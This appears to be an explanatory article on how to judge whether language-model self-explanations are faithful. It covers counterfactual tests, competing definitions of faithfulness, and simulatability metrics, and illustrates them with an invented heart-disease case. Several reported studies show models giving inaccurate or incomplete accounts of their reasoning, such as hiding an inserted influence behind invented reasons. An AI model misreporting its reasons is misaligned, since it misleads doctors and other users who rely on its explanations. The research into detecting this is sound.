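# Unfaithful or uninformative: how to classify language model explanations that fail to predict metric changes

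## The question, and an example used throughout

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. People use such models to answer questions, write code and assess cases, and they often want to know why a model answered as it did. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model, which then writes a self-explanation, an account in words of why it gave its output. These accounts usually read well. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) attributes part of their appeal to the plain language, which creates a strong impression of transparency. The paper distinguishes two properties that readers easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, and faithfulness is roughly how well it reflects the process behind the answer.

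A model can write a self-explanation before or after its answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text that comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, an order that *NeuroFaith* (2025) calls "predict-then-explain". Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, expected chains of thought to reveal more than post-hoc explanations about how a model decides, but chains of thought did not do much better in their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

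The explainer does not have to be the model that answered. A second model can propose reasons after reading only the question and the answer. An interpretability tool takes the activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, and turns them into something a person can read, such as a list of active features or a short description. The thing explained does not have to be a language model either. In *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model explained why a planned change to a machine-learning pipeline should alter the pipeline's test score. "Explained system" here means whatever the explanation is about, whether that is the explainer itself, another model, a component of a network or an outside pipeline.

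### Testing an explanation by changing something

Nobody has an independent record of the true causes to compare any of these explanations with. A researcher can instead work out what an explanation implies about a slightly different situation, create that situation, and check whether the implication holds.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a small function, randomNum(max, min). It incorrectly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the arithmetic gives 2 to 11. The parameter names may have caused the error, because "max" and "min" suggest a range. If so, neutral names should prevent it. The researchers' pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and sampled 30 fresh answers. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers to the original script and in 1 of 30 after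 the renaming.

The renaming is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what it affects. The script with the new names is a counterfactual input, an altered version of the original. The fall from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30 is the metric change, the measured effect of the intervention. Other studies use different interventions and metrics. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the intervention removes selected features from a model's internal activations, and the metric change is the resulting change in the answer's probability. In the experiments of Ning and colleagues, the metric change is the change in a test score after an intervention such as adjusting how a classifier encodes molecules.

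There must also be a predictor, a person or model that uses the explanation to infer what the explained model will do in a new situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five language models as predictors. Each predicted the explained model's answer to a counterfactual question, once given only that model's original answer and once given its explanation too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after experiment with both human users and language models.

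The predictor has to predict the model's answers, and knowing the facts of the subject may not be enough. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was correct about Morocco but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer.

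### An invented patient

The following example and its numbers are invented. Its form comes from Mayne and colleagues, who turned records from a public heart-disease dataset into short patient descriptions and asked 18 models for a diagnosis and an explanation.

A model receives a description of a 45-year-old man with chest pain that does not suggest a heart problem. His blood pressure, cholesterol and resting ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) are normal, and he has no exercise-induced angina (chest pain brought on by exertion). The model predicts that he does not have heart disease and assigns a probability of 0.20 that he does.

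An experimenter now makes two separate edits to the original description, changing one detail at a time. Adding exercise-induced angina raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.85, a metric change of +0.65, and flips the answer to yes. Making the man twenty years older raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.22, a change of +0.02, and leaves the answer the same. For this patient, the model's answer depends heavily on angina and hardly at all on an increase in age.

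These figures describe the model and don't show whether the man is ill. Real models are not good at this task. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, none got more than 61% of the heart-disease diagnoses right. But a model can be wrong about the patient and still correctly explain how it reached its answer.

Suppose the model had explained its original answer in one of four ways. The table shows what a reader could expect from each explanation before seeing the results.

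| Explanation | What the model writes | Expected if angina is turned on | Expected if he is 20 years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | "The absence of angina decided it. Age hardly mattered." | A large rise | Almost no change |
| Vague | "I weighed the whole profile." | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular |
| False | "His age decided it." | Little change | A large rise |
| Partial | "The normal ECG counted against disease." | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
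| *Measured result* | | *0.20 to 0.85* | *0.20 to 0.22* |

Readers of the precise explanation correctly predict the effect of both edits. They could not have predicted the exact figure of 0.85, but they would know which edit matters. The remark about age is useful in itself, because a denial is as testable as a claim. Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the same point in an online summary of their paper: if a model used in hiring denies considering gender, an observer will expect the same decision when the applicant's gender is switched.

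The vague explanation, "I weighed the whole profile", fits any pair of results, including one where age produced the big jump and angina the small one. A strict reader might take it to mean that no single feature dominated, and then the jump to 0.85 would count against it, but the example treats it as the stock phrase it usually is. Chen and colleagues call an input "unsimulatable" when an explanation implies nothing about how the model will respond to it. In one of their illustrations, the statement that omnivores can eat meat gives no clue to how a model will answer when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. Both edits are unsimulatable from the vague explanation, so readers have to rely on what they already know. They may predict well, since pain on exertion is a familiar warning sign of heart disease, but the explanation would not have helped them.

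The false explanation leads readers to make two wrong predictions. They expect the probability to rise when the man turns 65, but it barely changes. They also expect angina to have little effect, but it reverses the answer. A reader who would have guessed correctly about angina from general knowledge may abandon that guess after reading the explanation.

Real models produce accounts like this. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning text of three models, which then continued as if they had written it. In one case, the models were asked to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted sentence told them to avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans. Across 50 such questions, items that had appeared in over 99% of the lists appeared in only 8% to 26% after the insertion. When asked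 why the item was missing, the models rarely mentioned the inserted reason. Qwen3-8B did so 1% of the time, and Qwen3-235B had the highest rate of the three, at 18%. Common replies instead cited a wish for a diversity of fields or a focus on work done mainly in the 20th century. When the inserted reason was milder, Qwen3-235B disclosed it 71% of the time, so the same model can report an influence in one setting and invent a substitute in another.

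The partial explanation is true. In this invented example, an abnormal ECG would have raised the probability of disease, so the normal one did count against it. But the explanation implies nothing about angina or age, so for these two edits it is no more informative than the vague explanation. Changing the ECG to abnormal would distinguish the two, because the partial explanation implies that the probability would rise and the vague one still implies nothing. How uninformative an explanation looks therefore depends partly on which edits the experimenter picks.

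An explanation can also mislead by leaving out a cause. People who hear one reason tend to assume that it was the main one, so a reader who hears only about the ECG will expect the answer to stay the same when angina is added. Mayne and colleagues report a similar case from a task using 1994 census data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and named her occupation as the dominant factor. It did not mention race or marital status. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, the predictors expected another yes because the occupation was the same, but Claude answered no. Race and marital status changed together, so the case does not show which of them mattered, but it does show that Claude's explanation, a long paragraph, left out at least one cause.

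### Which failures are unfaithful?

Three of the four explanations fail to predict what the edits do. The vague one contains no testable claim, the false one contains a testable claim that is wrong, and the partial one contains a correct claim about a factor that neither edit changed. A test that records only whether the predictor guessed correctly can miss these differences. The question is which of these failures should be called "unfaithful".

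Researchers disagree on the answer. Mayne and colleagues list several ways for an explanation to count as unfaithful on their measure, and two of them closely match the patient example. "Spurious attribution" gives weight to a feature that had no influence, and "critical omission" leaves out a feature that did. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, instead separates false explanations from partial ones, placing made-up reasons under fabrication and skipped steps or unmentioned assumptions under omission. Another category, pragmatic distortion, covers arguments that sound valid but overemphasise the supporting considerations and downplay the rest.

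Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an omitted cause as unfaithfulness. They argue that a network's computation is spread over so many parts that any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out, so a missing cause may only show that the explanation is incomplete. The vague explanation is hard to classify under any of these views because it credits no wrong feature and may even be literally true.

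The choice of word matters because the two failures need different remedies. An empty explanation needs more content, while a false one needs different content. Ning and colleagues tried to fix emptiness by asking for six specific commitments: the direction of the effect, its size, something observable along the way, the conditions under which the change should help, a result that would refute the explanation, and a counterfactual. In one of their studies, notes with all six rose from 1 in 144 to 20 in 144. This made the notes modestly more testable, but it doesn't make the commitments correct. A model that wrongly reports that age decided the diagnosis could supply all six and only add detail to a false explanation.

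*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes training models not to misreport the causes of their decisions. The procedure inserts a factor into the input, checks whether the decision changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the factor if and only if the decision changed. For the heart-disease model, this reward would discourage both citing age and omitting angina.

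Asking the model again may sometimes be an easier way to fix omissions. Zaman and Srivastava planted hints in exam-style questions and sampled many chains of thought from models that had switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for the small model gemma-3-4b-it, but below 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples hardly helped. Even the result for gemma-3-4b-it is of limited use to someone who sees only one explanation.

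The reader's next step also depends on the diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical or too far from the user's task to help. A doctor who gets "I weighed the whole profile" can at least see that it contains nothing to act on and ask a follow-up question. But "his age decided it" gives the doctor no such warning, and the doctor may trust the model's answer for the next 45-year-old whose record doesn't mention chest pain on exertion.

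## What faithfulness means

Researchers who disagree about which explanations are unfaithful often start from the same definition. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on explanations written by people, then uses it to explain another model's decisions. The generator learns to write what people find convincing, but nothing in its training makes the text match the other model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible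 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind.

The reverse can happen too. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes activations in words and another rebuilds the activations from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the first network could use ordinary words as a private code. The second would then recover the activations from text no person can understand.

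Usefulness is a third property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking highlights will make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore don't accept better user performance as evidence of faithfulness, and they also don't accept human ratings of explanations. Faithful explanations can also be of little use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) found that word highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of how a model used the text supplied with a question.

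### Three assumptions behind the tests

The definition leaves a model's "reasoning" undefined and gives no method for comparing an explanation with it, so researchers devised their own tests. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed these tests and identified three assumptions that the tests rely on, but did not defend the assumptions.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. An explanation is also unfaithful if applying it produces different decisions from the model's. If the heart-disease model's explanation were a rule such as "no angina, no disease", a researcher could apply the rule to many patients and count how often it matched the model's predictions. When the explanation isn't a rule, a person can read it alongside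 the input and guess the model's answer.

Taken literally, this assumption is false. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another can use the formula n(n+1)/2. They give the same answer for every n but work differently, so accurate descriptions of the two should differ. A test that relies on the model assumption would count that difference as a fault.

The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If two 45-year-old men have nearly identical records and the model predicts "no" for both, the explanations for the two predictions should be nearly identical. If an explanation method attributes one prediction to cholesterol and the other to age, that pair is enough to show the method is unfaithful. Showing that a method is faithful would require checking a huge number of pairs.

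According to the *linearity assumption*, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Heat maps rely on this assumption when they score each word of an input by its importance. A researcher can test a heat map by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the model's decision changes. But the parts often interact. A model might treat angina as serious only in patients with high blood pressure, and then no single number can measure how much angina matters.

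Under any of the three assumptions, one counterexample is enough to show that a method is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it must omit something or get something wrong, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They want a graded measure instead, so that researchers can say when a method is faithful enough to use. A method might be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for only some inputs. They left the measure as an open problem. Researchers have since proposed many graded scores, but the scores measure different things.

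### Four readings in current use

Current work interprets "reflects the model's reasoning" in at least four ways.

On the **process reading**, a faithful explanation matches what happens inside the network. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which only edit inputs and compare outputs cannot establish this. A model could use entirely separate parameters to compute its answer and to write its explanation, and the two could still be consistent. They therefore call such tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

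*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* describes a test that examines a model's activations. Five models answered questions twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features resembling concepts, to list the features active at each answer. In the direct run, they then removed the features common to both runs and measured how far the answer's probability fell. It fell much further than when they removed the same number of other active features at random, which had almost no effect.

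Counting the shared features alone was much less revealing. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than the baseline to show an above-median fall in probability. The test also doesn't examine the words of the chain of thought. In a case study, some of the shared concepts that mattered most to the answer did not appear in the text. A high score shows that the two runs use the same internal features, but the written reasoning can still omit them.

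The **behaviour reading** requires an explanation to agree with what the model does on related inputs. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The stated principle does not fit both choices, regardless of what the network computed internally.

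Agreement can be a weak requirement, since an explanation with no implications never disagrees with anything. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should also help an observer predict the model's behaviour, and they score it by how much the observer's predictions improve. An explanation with no implications therefore scores zero.

The **dependence reading** applies to text a model writes before its answer. The text is faithful if the answer causally depends on it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks where a fixed rule turns the model's written working into an answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric entries true or false, then gives a total score. If someone changes a two-point entry from true to false, the total should fall by two. The other tasks used checklists for fact-checking,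 queries for testing claims against a table, and step-by-step traces of short programs.

The researchers first checked whether each model's answer followed from its own working. Then they edited the working to correct or introduce mistakes, left the original question in place and asked for the answer again. Under a strict score, an item counted only if the answer followed from the working both before and after the edit.

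On three of the four tasks, the strict score averaged about 20 percentage points below the score before editing across twelve models. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest drop, on program traces. Its answers followed from its own traces 74% of the time, but its strict score was only 16%. A capable model can work out a program's output directly from the code, so it may not need the trace. On the chemistry task, where the total has to come from the rubric, Llama-3.1 70B dropped only from 70% to 64%. Models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected one.

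Part of the drop may have come from models' difficulty applying the rule. When Somov and colleagues let models pass the working to a tool that computed the answer, the gap shrank to under 3 points in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was a computation problem. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tool's output counted as the model's answer. A model only had to copy the edited working correctly to appear faithful, whatever it would have answered on its own.

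It is also unclear whether the models should have followed the edits. The standard prompt did not warn them that the working might be edited, and a model could reasonably treat a rubric that contradicted the student's answer as a mistake. Telling models to trust the edited version had mixed results. With the strongest wording, Qwen-3 8B's strict score rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the same model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its grading score to 73%, but its fact-checking score stayed low, at 29%.

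A model that overrides a corrupted rubric may still have filled in the original rubric correctly. Dependence means that the text affects the answer, and false statements can affect it too.

On the **disclosure reading**, a faithful explanation names the factors that influenced the output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model judges the case and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly", and the new explanation should mention the secrecy if and only if the judgement changes. They test only the factor they inserted and don't try to find out what produced the original judgement. Other researchers' hint tests and word-insertion tests also cover only the inserted factor.

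Even under this reading, someone has to decide what counts as disclosure. A simple program can search the chain of thought for words from the hint, or another model can judge whether there are signs that the hint affected the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports faithfulness rates of 74.8% and 94.8% from two classifiers, and compares them with an earlier study's 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1. The paper treats these as measurements of different things, not conflicting results.

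### Do the readings agree in practice?

A chain of thought can fail to disclose what influenced an answer and still affect that answer, so whether it counts as faithful depends on the definition. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that did not disclose an influential hint and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint.

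In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one faithfulness test and checked whether their scores on other tests also improved. Four of the tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If the tests measured a single quality, improvements should have carried over much more often.

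Another test removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test carried over better to tests of the other kind, improving scores in 47 of 55 cases. So the tests have something in common, but a good result on one doesn't remove the need to run another.

### The patient example under each reading

In the invented heart-disease example, adding angina raised the model's probability of disease from 0.20 to 0.85, but making the man 20 years older raised it only to 0.22. The table gives the result for each of the four explanations of the original "no".

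| Explanation | Process | Behaviour | Dependence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise: "The absence of angina decided it. Age hardly mattered." | Probably faithful | Faithful | Faithful only if the answer needed the text | Faithful |
| Vague: "I weighed the whole profile." | Perhaps faithful, but coarse | No disagreement, but no help | Probably unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| False: "His age decided it." | Almost certainly unfaithful | Unfaithful | Possibly faithful | Unfaithful |
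| Partial: "The normal ECG counted against disease." | Probably faithful, but incomplete | No help with these edits, some help with an ECG edit | Possibly faithful | Unfaithful |

The verdicts in the process column are tentative because the two edits show only how the model's output changes with its input. The model may well have processed every detail of the record, in which case the vague explanation is true. The partial explanation is true if the ECG entered the computation as that explanation describes.

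The dependence column applies only to explanations written before the answer, since a later explanation cannot have influenced it. To test dependence, an experimenter could replace the explanation with dots. Removing "I weighed the whole profile" would probably change nothing, but removing a remark about the ECG might shift the probability, because the remark contains something the model could use.

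A sentence about age might also pass. The model could write that the man is only 45 and rely on that sentence to answer no. For a 65-year-old, it might write about the absence of angina instead and still answer no. The sentence about age would then have affected the answer even though the man's age made almost no difference.

The disclosure test applies to the explanation a model gives after the edit, so we assume here that the model explains the edited case in the same style as the original. The vague and partial explanations fail because they leave out angina, which changed the answer. The precise explanation passes, although a program that only searched for words might wrongly penalize it for mentioning age.

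The label for the vague and partial explanations therefore depends on the reading of faithfulness. The false explanation fails on three readings, and it could pass on the fourth, dependence, only because that reading doesn't require an explanation to be true. The significance of a failed prediction also depends on the reading. If an explanation doesn't predict the rise to 0.85, that counts directly against it on the stronger behaviour reading, but is indirect evidence at best on the process reading. It has no bearing on dependence, because a test of dependence changes the explanation and keeps the patient the same.

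### What an explanation should count as claiming

Faithfulness is hard to define partly because an explanation's wording or format may not make clear what readers should conclude from it. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They discuss systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second produces the output using only those words. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, because the second component receives no other input.

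But the first component could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by selecting words near the start of a film review if the review is positive and near the end if it is negative. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier that received only the positions of the selected words. It recovered one system's decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, though this does not prove that the system used such a code. Readers could be wrong to assume that the model based its decision on the meaning of the highlighted words. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg propose that an explanation should also match what people naturally take it to say about the model's behaviour.

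Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, develop this idea for explanations that either list the important features of an input or give each feature an importance score. They first prove that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a small model with four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Three explanations give the features different importance scores, so each has a different top two.

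| Top two features | Model's score with only these two | Model's score without these two | Average squared error in predicting single-feature effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

*Sufficiency* is highest for the features that best keep the score high on their own, here features 2 and 3. *Comprehensiveness* is highest for the features whose removal lowers the score most, here 3 and 4. *Infidelity* measures the error in an explanation's predicted effects, and it is zero for the explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest. All the calculations are correct, but the most faithful explanation is different under each criterion.

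Shanklin and colleagues write such criteria in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\left[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\right]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* is the input and *s* is the model's score for the output in question. The distribution *ν* determines the comparisons, or which altered inputs to try. The rule *ℓ* is the assessment, which grades the model's response to each alteration. *𝒜* is the aggregation, which combines the grades into one number, usually by averaging. Σ is the whole set of choices. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria this way to show where any two of them differ.

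In the patient example, let the score be the model's probability of "no disease", which starts at 0.80. One possible criterion changes the feature an explanation names and grades the explanation by how far the score falls. An explanation that names angina gets 0.65, because the score falls to 0.15. One that names age gets 0.02. The partial explanation names the ECG, so it would get some credit. If the criterion instead required every explanation to predict the effect of angina, the partial explanation would get none.

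To grade the vague explanation, someone must first decide which features it names. If "the whole profile" means all of them, the explanation passes a sufficiency test perfectly, because keeping every feature leaves the input unchanged. This result is absurd, since the doctor learns nothing from the explanation, and it comes entirely from treating the sentence as a list of features.

### Reasons for a credit denial

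Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because the general demand for accuracy leaves choices open, and that anyone who uses a criterion has to justify those choices. They describe three kinds of consideration that can help: explanatory ones, about the form of the explanation and what it explains; institutional ones, about the rules it must follow; and normative ones, about the purposes it serves.

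Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the decision, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons automatically. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its Shapley value, which is the average effect of changing that factor over every order in which the factors could change. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

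Three considerations support choosing a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, it should help applicants see where they fell short, and one of the regulator's example methods compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but the researchers' own illustration used a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

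Deciding how to treat factors that interact is harder. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 points to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The applicant would have no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it contained an error.

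Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this case, but it would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one would then change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. The legal rules require accurate reasons but include no method for dividing a joint effect.

Shanklin and colleagues' work therefore doesn't settle how to classify an explanation that fails to predict. It covers feature lists and importance scores, although they suggest that a similar analysis could extend to other forms. The functional also uses only the model's scores on original and altered inputs, so it doesn't cover the process reading. They give an example of two rival conceptions of faithfulness, one requiring an explanation to match the model's internal computation and the other requiring the score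 to fall when the features it identifies are removed. Anyone using the functional has to choose between such conceptions beforehand.

Once someone has chosen the behaviour reading, the functional shows what else they must specify, and the label may then depend on the setting. A hospital that wants doctors to know which new findings would reverse the model's answer has good reason to include the angina edit, and with that edit included, the partial explanation fails. A developer checking whether the model reads ECG results in the right direction could test the same explanation with an ECG edit and find it faithful.

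## Informativeness: how much an explanation helps someone predict the model

On the behaviour reading, a good explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, a property researchers call simulatability. To measure it, they have to decide what a predictor should do when an explanation doesn't indicate the model's answer. Chen and colleagues let the predictor mark such cases as unsimulatable. Otherwise, the predictor infers the answer from the explanation. For example, if a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, the predictor should infer that it will also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?".

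It is often unclear which questions an explanation covers. For example, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked annotators whether the explanation logically entails an answer, with ordinary human knowledge filling any gaps. Agreement on factual yes/no questions was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So people can disagree about whether an explanation is uninformative even before checking it against the model.

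### Generality and precision

Language models first write new questions for which the explanation should help readers predict the model's answer, ten per explanation in the factual task. Readers then remove the unsimulatable questions, those where they can't infer the model's answer from the explanation. The remaining questions, $q_1$ to $q_n$, form a set called $C^*$, which the test describes with two scores.

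$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha(q_i,q_j)}{n(n-1)}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[h(q_i)=o(q_i)\right]}{n}$$

In the first formula, $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions, so generality is high when the explanation covers questions that differ from each other. In the second, $h(q_i)$ is the answer a reader infers from the explanation, and $o(q_i)$ is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so precision is the fraction of inferences that are correct.

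The explanation "all birds can fly" can be tested on three new questions: can penguins fly, can ostriches fly, and can sparrows fly? One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". Each pair shares one word out of three, so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3. A reader infers yes to all three questions. If the model answers yes only for sparrows, precision is 1/3.

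An explanation with low generality resembles an empty one because it applies to little beyond the original case. If its precision is low, readers will expect answers the model doesn't give, so it resembles a false explanation. In the heart-disease example, "his age decided it" would have a precision of zero on the two edits.

Neither match is exact. Generality depends on how different the questions are, not how many there are, so an explanation that covers only two very different questions can score well. An explanation such as "I weighed the whole profile" leaves $C^*$ empty, so both formulas divide by zero and the least informative explanations get no score, when one might expect them to get the worst. The share of questions that readers can simulate detects these explanations better. In the factual task, that share was 59%, even though the question writers were trying to produce simulatable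 questions.

Low precision can also result from a model's mistaken belief about a related fact. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to agree that pigs can. A model that wrongly believes pigs are not omnivores will disagree, but this is consistent with its explanation.

On the factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. To check that the score can detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Precision was almost unrelated to generality, with correlations below 0.05. It was also almost unrelated to plausibility, or how good an explanation seemed to people. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision, although different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other.

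But a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped. The answers were yes or no, and a reader who saw only the model's original answer might have predicted nearly as well.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues therefore have each predictor make two predictions, with the model's original answer in view both times and its explanation only once. The simulatability gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. To allow for the fact that a good predictor has less room to improve, they divide this by the largest possible gain. The result is Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

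$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations.

| Correct without | Correct with | Calculation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 85 | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 / 0.30 | 0 |
| 70 | 55 | −0.15 / 0.30 | −0.5 |

NSG is the fraction of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. The predictor starts with 30 errors in 100 cases, so an NSG of 0.5 means that it makes 15 fewer errors, and −0.5 means that it makes 15 more. If it had started with 90 correct, five more correct answers would have been enough for an NSG of 0.5. A few cases can therefore change the score a lot when the baseline is high. The scale is also lopsided. The best possible score is 1, but a predictor that fell from 70 correct to none would score −2.33.

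An NSG of zero can't show whether explanations are empty or false. The explanations may change none of the predictions, as one would expect if every explanation were "I weighed the whole profile". Or they may correct ten predictions and spoil ten others, as a mixture of true and false explanations might. The predictor gets 70 correct in both cases, but a reader would be better off without some of the explanations in the second.

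One kind of explanation tested in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) named only the word that had most influenced a model's answer, such as "Arthur". When the predictor was given these explanations for answers by Llama-3-8B, 58 predictions went from wrong to right, 62 went from right to wrong, and 1,084 stayed the same. The explanations therefore changed whether the predictor was right in 120 cases, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only four cases in 1,204, or 0.3 percentage points.

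These counts alone aren't enough to classify the explanations. A language model predictor may change its prediction because of a small difference in its prompt, so some of the 62 worsened predictions may not come from false explanations. Randomly chosen words helped about as little as the influential ones. To find out what went wrong in a particular case, someone still has to read the explanation and check whether it implied the wrong answer.

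### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied NSG to 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical, and the others cover employees who may leave their jobs, people's incomes, a bank's marketing campaign, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. In every dataset except the self-driving one, the counterfactual is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The main results average over the five predictors.

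Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG, and NSG rose steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family. But Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the highest NSG, and size showed no clear relationship with NSG among the proprietary models. Even with the best explanations, about two-thirds of the errors remained, though some of these are unavoidable because models can answer the same question differently on different runs.

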